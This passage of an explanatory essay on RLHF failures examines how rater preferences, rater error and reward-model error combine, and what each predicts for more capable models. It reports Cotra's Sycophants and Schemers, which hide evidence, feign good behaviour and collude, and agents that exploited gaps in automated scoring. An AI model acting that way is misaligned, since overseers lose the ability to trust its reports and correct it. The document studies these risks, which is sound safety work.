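However, Armstrong and Mindermann note that anyone who interprets Alice's behavior this way is already making many assumptions. A third rater might like fluency but want to look careful whenever somebody supplies a critique. This rater would make the same choices as the truth-seeker, with or without the critique. To rule this explanation out, researchers have to assume that the critique changed what the rater knew but not what they wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, because observation alone can't establish them. The assumption about the critique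 is reasonable when it points out a bug in a program, but less secure when it tells a user that they are being flattered, since the user may reject the flattery out of embarrassment.

Ordinary reward modeling makes a stronger assumption. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a common way to allow for differences between raters, which is to give each rater a single number, fixed across contexts, for how closely their choices follow the hidden score. This separates wants from errors by counting only inconsistency as error and any consistent lean as part of what raters want, so the truth-seeking rater would be modeled as wanting fluency.

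A more accurate assumption about how people err can make their choices more informative. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which two rewards lie near a hole. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward they prefer, so their choice doesn't show which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they value more, so an observer who knows the person is an optimist can learn their preference from the mistake.

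Pairwise choices can also hide how preferences vary within a group, even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose half of the first group ranks three responses X, Y, Z and the other half ranks them Z, Y, X. In the second group, all six rankings are equally common. If each rater judges one pair, every pair splits 50–50 in both groups. If raters rank all three responses, Y never comes first in the first group but comes first a third of the time in the second. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a general result by Qin and colleagues that identifying the mix of preferences requires rankings of at least three responses. But even complete rankings don't show whether raters want what they rank first or have misjudged it.

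### Causes that work only together

Even if researchers could measure rater preference, rater error and reward-model error perfectly, they might not be able to say how much of a failure each one caused.

In the example of the flawed proof, the correct response A scores 8. The flattering response B deserves a 3, and each of the three sources adds 2 points to its score:

| Sources present | B's score | Does B beat A? |
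|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | No |
| Any one | 5 | No |
| Any two | 7 | No |
| All three | 9 | Yes |

A but-for test checks whether B would still have won without a given source. Removing any one of the three sources makes A win, so the test attributes the whole failure to each of them, and the shares add up to 300%.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, gives shares that add up to 100%. It averages the change each source makes when it is added, over every possible order of adding the sources one at a time. B wins only when the last of the three sources is added, and each source comes last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third of the blame.

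Dividing responsibility for a failure equally among the three sources, when each is necessary, makes the shares depend on how the investigator groups them. If rater preference and rater error are treated as a single source called "the raters", there are two necessary sources and each gets half. The reward model's share then rises from a third to a half, although nothing about the reward model, the raters or the responses has changed.

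The shares also depend on which result the investigator divides among the sources. Suppose preference adds 3 points to B's score, rater error 1.8 and reward-model error 1.2. B still scores 9, and it needs all three sources to win, because removing even the smallest leaves it at 7.8, behind A. Each source therefore still gets a one-third share of B's win, but the shares of the 6-point gap between B's score and its true reward are 50%, 30% and 20%. Both calculations are correct, and no experiment can show which one measures blame.

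But-for tests can also miss causes. Suppose that rater preferences and reward-model error each add 6 points to B's score and rater error adds none. B now scores 15, and removing either source still leaves it at 9, ahead of A. Under the test, neither counts as a cause, and a developer who fixed only one would still see B win.

How hard the developer searches for high scores matters too. If the policy writes B 1% of the time, a single sample is B only 1% of the time, even with all three sources present. Best-of-100 sampling finds at least one B, and therefore selects it, with probability

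$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

Search is therefore also necessary for B to become common. If the investigator includes it as a fourth source, each Shapley share falls from a third to about a quarter. The policy must also be able to write B at all, and counting that ability would reduce the shares again.

Removing one source of failure may also change another. The reward model in the example learned from raters' choices to overrate warmth. If critiques led raters to reject more of the warm, confident responses, a retrained reward model might give less weight to warmth. The critiques would then have removed some reward-model error along with the rater error. An investigator could credit the reward model's improvement to the raters, whose choices changed, or to the reward model itself, which generalized better from the new choices.

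The overoptimization in AlpacaFarm raises the same difficulty, since it came from noisy labels and limited data in combination.

### Preferences formed while rating

Some raters may have no definite informed judgment, although the discussion so far has assumed that each rater has one, even if nobody can observe it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research to distinguish several kinds of answer. A person may hold a stable opinion, put one together on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, or have no opinion and answer only because somebody asked.

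In two datasets of human ratings on 100-point scales, some annotators gave very different ratings to the same or similar content. One annotator rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a friendly greeting, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. Another rated the harmfulness of two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and gave one 100 and the other 0. Across three pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings, 71% of annotators' paired ratings differed by no more than 15 points, and 17% differed by more than 30.

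Most of those judgments were therefore fairly stable. Ghafouri and colleagues also classified 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges and attributed 57% of them to people having no real opinion. They selected only cases where the ratings differed by at least 15 points, so the figure doesn't estimate how often raters in general lack opinions.

The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistent annotators may be more permissive, or those who give high ratings may appear more consistent because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 on the scale has little room to vary.

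In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested raters for choice blindness. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data. After some comparisons, a new page showed the response they had chosen and asked for a written justification. In four comparisons, the page instead showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that called it their choice.

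Participants did not report the swap in 91% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 participants reported none of their four swaps. In one case, a participant had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the other response, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

The justifications suggest that people remembered more than the headline figure implies:

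| Justification after a swap | Share |
|---|---|
| Reported the swap | 9.0% |
| Matched the response they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Matched the response displayed | 21.0% |
| Too vague to match either | 35.5% |

Some participants may also have noticed the swap and said nothing. Nine who had reported no swaps during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterward. The page showed only one response and no label, so participants had to rely on memory.

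More importantly, Wu swapped the responses after people had chosen, so the experiment doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary. A person can have a good reason for a choice and forget it a few seconds later. The 91% therefore doesn't estimate how many preference labels are wrong. The experiment is much better evidence against relying on raters' explanations to learn why they chose a response, since at least a fifth of the explanations after a swap defended a choice the person hadn't made.

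Wu cites earlier experiments with faces in which false feedback about a choice influenced later choices. If the same happens with text, asking raters to explain their choices could change their preferences. Testing this would require asking people to choose again, which Wu did not do.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this kind, without any deception. Ten people compared answers to their own ChatGPT queries and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They favored the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had originally called one response much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

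A 68% repeat rate is compatible with a real preference. Leaving ties aside, suppose that a person chooses the same response with probability $p$ on each occasion. The two choices then agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which is 68% when $p$ is 0.8. Someone who favors a response four times out of five has a preference, though not a perfectly stable one. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that averaging is often reasonable in such cases. It works less well if the answer depends on something irrelevant, such as the wording of the question, because a different wording would produce a different average.

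Model raters are not necessarily more stable than human raters. Wu had 15 language models choose a response and explain why, then calmly told them that they had preferred the other one. Nine models almost never accepted this false claim, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 accepted it 1.5% of the time when it had explained its choice, but 51.7% of the time when it had given no reasons. In a separate test, the user correctly stated the model's choice but urged it to reconsider. The median rate of giving in was 91.4% across the 13 models that Wu tested properly.

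A rater's mood or fatigue could also affect what they prefer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that raters under sustained strain, for example from reading distressing material, may come to favor responses that offer immediate and unconditional validation. The paper contains no data from raters, and its evidence that annotation work can be distressing comes mainly from content moderation, not from comparing responses. It makes five predictions and describes a planned pilot study of outputs from three Tülu 3 checkpoints, but reports no results. The pilot could not show that raters' moods caused any pattern in those outputs.

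The paper calculates how a small effect could matter. If strain affects 20% of judgments and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose a validating response in those cases, they choose it 3 percentage points more often overall. An increase from 50% to 53% equals 0.12 points of reward. With $\beta$ at 0.25, the exact solution for the optimized policy multiplies the odds of that response relative to the alternative by about 1.6. These inputs are illustrative, so the calculation shows only that the effect could survive training if it exists.

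An effect of fatigue on raters' choices, if it exists, would be hard to classify. Suppose an exhausted rater fully understands two responses and chooses the more comforting one, then chooses the other after a night's sleep. The rater had all the relevant information both times, so by the usual definition neither choice was an error. Calling the first choice a mistake requires deciding that the rested judgment should take priority over the tired one.

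### Asking which change would fix the failure

These arguments show the limits of inferring causes from choices alone, but researchers can learn more from experiments. If they randomly give some raters critiques and retrain a model on each group's choices, the difference between the models is an effect of the critiques. Researchers can measure this effect without knowing whether the critiques corrected the raters' beliefs or changed their tastes, but they need further assumptions to tell which happened.

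Developers can also openly choose a standard, such as the verdicts of rested raters who have seen both responses, read a sound critique of each and had access to the sources. Researchers can then measure rater error as the difference between those verdicts and the ones raters give under ordinary conditions. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that this standard comes from the developer rather than the data, but it doesn't make the measurement meaningless.

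Asking what would fix a failure also avoids having to divide the blame among the sources. In the example of the flawed proof, B leads A by 1 point, so any change that lowers B's score by more than 1 point relative to A's will put A ahead. Better information for raters, a better reward model, or a modest improvement in each could do this, and a developer can compare the cost and side effects of these options.

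Assigning each source a share of the failure can still be useful when the sources' effects are additive. In the exact solution for the optimized policy with $\beta = 1$, a source that adds 2 points to B's score multiplies the odds of B over A by about 7.4, whatever the other sources contribute. Researchers can therefore compare the sources by how much each changes the log odds. The shares become arbitrary when the result depends on a threshold, such as which response wins, or when fixing one source changes another.

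Because the causes can interact, developers should test possible fixes in every combination, as in the ideal test of the GPT-4o update. The results would apply only to the starting policy, prompts and amount of optimization used in the test. A developer who later optimized harder would need to test the fixes again.

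## What each cause predicts for systems more capable than their raters

A fix that works on one model may fail on its successor, because the causes of failure don't all change in the same way as models improve. A model is more capable than its raters at a task when it can write wrong answers whose errors they can't find with the time and tools they have. The table gives a forecast for each cause as models pass that point, and an observation that would count against that forecast.

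| Cause | Forecast | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rater preference | Raters' tastes need not change, but stronger models may cater to them better | Fully informed raters who judge the same old answers again depart further from the intended standard |
| Rater error | Grows as errors become harder to see | Under the same conditions, raters catch as large a share of stronger models' errors as of weaker models' |
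| Reward-model error | Shrinks with more data and larger reward models, but grows when new policies write unfamiliar responses | An old reward model predicts raters' choices between a new policy's responses as well as it did for the old policy's |
| Overoptimization | Depends on how hard developers optimize relative to the reward model's quality | With the same reward model and the same amount of optimization, more capable policies lose quality sooner |
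| Earlier training | Depends on the training data | Before feedback training, larger models show the behavior more often than smaller ones trained on the same data |

### Training that rewards looking good

The best-known arguments about highly capable models mostly concern rater error. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, separates goals that are easy to measure, such as persuading someone, from goals that are hard to measure, such as helping someone figure out what's true. Trial and error works for persuasion because anyone can try many arguments and see which ones change people's minds, but it doesn't work for helping someone find the truth because nobody can quickly check whether it succeeded. Christiano argues that machine learning will widen this gap by searching through far more strategies than people could try. He expects people to notice the bad results and improve their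 measures for a while, until doing so becomes too hard for human reasoning.

In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, Cotra (2021) compares human raters to an eight-year-old who inherits a $1 trillion company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can't check references or ask a trusted adult. If the child asks candidates to explain their strategies, he or she may hire someone whose terrible strategy sounds good. A trial period has the same weakness, since the child can judge only by visible results, such as the apparent bank balance.

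Cotra calls candidates who do whatever pleases the child Sycophants. If people later discover that a Sycophant model misled them and penalize it, the model may learn to stop misleading them or to hide the evidence better. She doubts people could tell which had happened if the model were good enough at hiding the evidence.

Her other dangerous candidates, Schemers, behave well only until they have the job. A model like this doesn't fit any row of the table. Its responses during training could fully deserve their scores. The scores from the raters, the reward model and the developer's standard could then all match, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the problem. Christiano describes a similar possibility, in which policies that seek influence do well in training because doing well is a good way to gain influence.

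The forecast for rater error concerns the share of errors that raters miss, which can rise even as the total number of missed errors falls. Suppose a weak model answers 40% of questions wrongly and raters accept 30% of those wrong answers, so 12% of all its answers are accepted errors. A stronger model answers only 10% wrongly, but raters accept 80% of those, so accepted errors make up 8% of its answers. Users are better off with the stronger model, but its raters provide much less protection against the errors that remain. If people also give stronger models harder work, the error rate may not fall, in which case the number of accepted errors will rise.

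The experiments above support only part of this forecast. Crowdworkers chose truthful corrections less reliably on harder misconceptions. In the part of Wen and colleagues' study that held up best when re-examined, feedback training made wrong programs harder to catch. Neither experiment compared raters' error rates across increasingly capable models.

### Persuasion and the volume of claims

Models can already change people's minds more effectively than skilled persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a political position before and after discussing it by text with a person or an AI system. Debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition raised agreement by 8.3 percentage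 points compared with a neutral conversation. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

Much of the advantage seems to come from saying more. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters given extra coaching. The limit also cut checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

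The study makes one step in Christiano's argument more plausible, since participants didn't notice inaccurate claims and were persuaded by them about as much as by accurate ones. But it doesn't measure how rater error grows with capability. The participants weren't raters, nobody asked them to find errors, the positions had no agreed right answer, and the researchers had told the models to persuade.

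The results also suggest a remedy that doesn't require smarter raters. If raters miss errors because they face too many claims at once, developers can shorten the answers or give raters more time for each claim. If raters still missed a larger share of stronger models' errors after those changes, the number of claims wouldn't be the main explanation.

Among participants who answered again a median of 10 months later, the AI systems' persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline wouldn't protect ordinary feedback training, which records a rater's verdict immediately after the rater reads the response.

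### Stable tastes and stronger models

These arguments don't require raters to like flattery more as models improve. Developers can also counter a preference with a written standard, for example by telling raters to choose the response that corrects the user whenever the user is wrong. That wouldn't work for rater error, because raters can't follow the rule if they don't know the user is wrong.

However, a stronger model may be better at giving people what they already like. In Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity after talking to an AI system or a professional fundraiser. They gave 14.7 pence more on average after talking to the AI system, and rated it more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. If a flattering answer gains 2 points today because raters like praise, more skillful flattery could gain 4 even if their tastes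 stayed the same.

Models can exploit a written standard in the same way. Cotra's Sycophants include those who satisfy "the letter of your instructions" regardless of the long-term consequences. If a standard forbids false praise, a model can still flatter a writer by discussing only the strengths of a bad essay. To check for this, developers could tell raters everything the answer left out and ask whether it still meets the standard. They would need to repeat the check for each new model, because a more capable model may often use loopholes that a weaker one never used.

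### Better reward models and harder optimization

More preference data and larger reward models should bring the reward closer to raters' verdicts, at least on familiar kinds of response. But a reward model can become more accurate on an old test set while its errors on a new policy's unfamiliar responses get worse, so developers need raters to judge those responses.

Improving the reward model doesn't reduce rater error. If raters miss more errors each year, the policy can become more misleading even as its reward model predicts their ratings more accurately.

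Overoptimization depends less on capability. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, quality peaked after a similar amount of optimization for both policy sizes they tried. Developers can also choose to optimize less. A more capable policy might still learn to exploit the reward model sooner, which would be evidence against the forecast in the table.

Overoptimization may also become harder to see, since a stronger policy may exploit its reward model with plausible mistakes instead of the bizarre style that raters noticed in the summarization study. Researchers could then conclude that overoptimization had disappeared when they had just stopped detecting it. Tasks with answer keys would help them tell the difference.

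Habits from earlier training should depend on the data used in that training, however capable the model is. The evidence on model size is mixed. Google's larger base models agreed with users more than its smaller ones did, but OpenAI's did not.

Greater knowledge could also make feedback training less harmful on some questions. Shapira and colleagues showed that optimization has little effect when the starting policy almost never agrees with the user's mistake. As models learn more, sycophancy might therefore concentrate on questions they are still unsure about, which raters are often unsure about too.

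### Learning more than the supervisor knows

Some researchers expect a capable model to learn the right behavior even from raters who make mistakes. In Cotra's account, optimists think that rewarding honest answers to questions people can check will probably produce a model that is also honest when people can't check its answers. Pessimists doubt that honesty is the easiest rule to learn.

"Say what is true" and "say what raters will accept" give the same answers wherever raters are right. Cotra illustrates this with a neural network that learns to recognize an invented kind of object from examples that are all red and all the same shape. The network may learn to look for the color when its developers meant the shape, and nothing in the examples shows that this is a mistake.

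Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the optimistic idea at OpenAI by using a weak model in place of human raters. They trained the weak model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then trained a strong model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they also trained the strong model on correct labels. Their measure of success was the performance gap recovered:

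$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model with weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

If the three accuracies are 75%, 60% and 90%, the strong model has recovered half the gap between 60% and 90%. If it only copies the weak model's mistakes, it recovers none of that gap.

GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when the training objective included a term that encouraged confident predictions. The results were much worse on the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, the task closest to feedback training. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

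This kind of success complicates the diagnosis of reward-model error. Suppose hurried raters give a wrong answer 7 points, but would give it 5 if they knew about the mistake. A reward model that has learned to detect the mistake might score it 5. By the definitions used here, the reward model has an error of −2, which cancels the raters' error of +2. A reward model that disagrees with its raters may therefore be more accurate than they are, and only informed judgments can show whether it is. Even this reward model would still reflect the raters' preferences, because its scores match what they would want if they were informed.

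Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic about human raters. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so copying human mistakes will be easier for them than copying a weak model's mistakes was for GPT-4. GPT-4 had also seen people perform similar tasks in its pretraining data. Knowledge that no person has would not appear in that data in the same way, so it might be harder to draw out.

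### Later work on weak supervision

More recent methods try to avoid human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which a model had to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. The method reached 80% accuracy, matching training on correct labels, while human annotators reached 60%. But it failed on a task where the right answer was whichever poem mentioned the sun, because that rule was unrelated to the model's existing concept of a good poem. Such a method might ignore a developer's unusual requirements as well as raters' peculiar tastes.

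Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested whether these methods find the truth when something else is more noticeable. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a correct and an incorrect solution to each math problem, and added a character who agreed with one of the solutions at random. They tried methods that use no labels and methods trained on easier questions with correct labels. None worked reliably when a distracting feature was prominent enough, and combining methods helped only partly. A method meant to get past raters' mistakes could therefore learn to favor whatever the user believes. The models had to judge each solution without writing out their reasoning, so a stronger setup may give better results.

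In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic had nine Claude agents search for better ways to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels. The weak teacher had half a billion parameters and the strong student had four billion. Two of the human researchers had already spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences. They recovered 23% of the performance gap between the teacher and a student trained on correct labels. The agents recovered 97% after another five days.

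The improvement did not carry over to a production-scale model. When the researchers applied one of the agents' best methods to Claude Sonnet 4, it raised the score by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they had not found a good way to extract the model's own judgments. The 97% result is good evidence that weak labels can be enough for a particular pair of small models, but it provides little evidence about whether human raters can train a model that knows more than they do.

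### When the rater is a model

If a model does the rating, developers can upgrade the rater along with the policy. Rater error then depends on whether the rater's ability to find errors grows as quickly as the policy's ability to hide or produce them.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with games between an overseer and an opponent. They gave models a separate Elo rating for each role, as in chess. If the overseer's rating is $E_G$ and the opponent's is $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

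$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

They then estimated how much each rating rises with a model's general capability. Suppose an overseer wins 80% of the time, and its opponent then gains 400 points of general capability, each of which adds half a point to its game rating. If the overseer doesn't improve, as a human rater might not, it wins 56% of the time. If it also gains 400 points, it wins 86% of the time when each adds 0.7 points to its game rating, but only 72% when each adds 0.3.

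In three of the four games, general capability helped overseers more than opponents. One of these was debate, in which two models argue opposite sides and a judge who can't see the source material decides who is right. More capable judges did better on most of the question sets, and more capable debaters were no harder to judge. The exception was a game in which one model hides a flaw in a program and another inspects the code. Stronger models gained more as attackers than as inspectors, but this was mainly because more of their planted flaws worked, and the ones that worked were no harder to find.

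Engels and colleagues also considered closing large gaps in capability in steps, with each overseer checking a somewhat stronger model that then becomes the next overseer. Every step has to succeed, so a chain of three steps that each work 90% of the time works only 73% of the time. Even with the best number of steps, they estimated that oversight across a 400-point gap would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% in the other games. The debate result is barely better than no oversight, because a judge who guesses wins half of all debates.

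The researchers instructed the opponents to deceive, whereas a policy in training would have to learn misleading behavior from its rewards. The games are therefore better evidence that the effect of capability varies between tasks than of how often model raters would fail.

Model raters can also have preferences. The commercial models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose flattering responses much more often than people did. If the rater and the policy share pretraining data, they may also share blind spots, and making both more capable might not remove them. Developers could test for shared blind spots by comparing how often a rater catches errors made by its own model family with how often it catches errors from another family that are equally hard to detect.

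Cotra's optimists and pessimists also disagree about using models as raters. Optimists would reward models for reporting each other's bad behavior. Pessimists expect that most powerful models would be Schemers, which don't care about human approval and would do better by cooperating with each other.

### When the rater is an automated test

Praise and a confident tone don't affect unit test results, so rewarding code that passes its tests removes the most obvious ways for flattery to earn reward. Shapira and colleagues think their results support supervision by explicit rules or by models, which could avoid human annotators' biases. If a reward meant to check correctness still favors agreement, they call this a specification failure, because whoever wrote the check left something out.

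A more capable policy may find more of the gaps in a fixed test. The agents that Anthropic set to work on weak supervision found gaps in the automated scoring. On math problems, they discovered that the most common answer was often correct. On coding problems, they worked out how to group solutions by the model that had written them, then used the fact that some groups were correct more often. Both tricks could raise the score without using the weak labels or drawing out the strong model's knowledge. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had already tried to remove such patterns from the data.

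Limiting how often the agents could submit answers suppressed the exploitation only when the limit was very strict, such as about 10 submissions in hundreds of hours. Under looser limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and still exploited the scoring.

Developers can detect this kind of failure with a second test that the policy has never trained against, but someone has to understand the task well enough to write one without the same gaps. That may become difficult if very few people understand the most important domains, as Christiano expects in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*.
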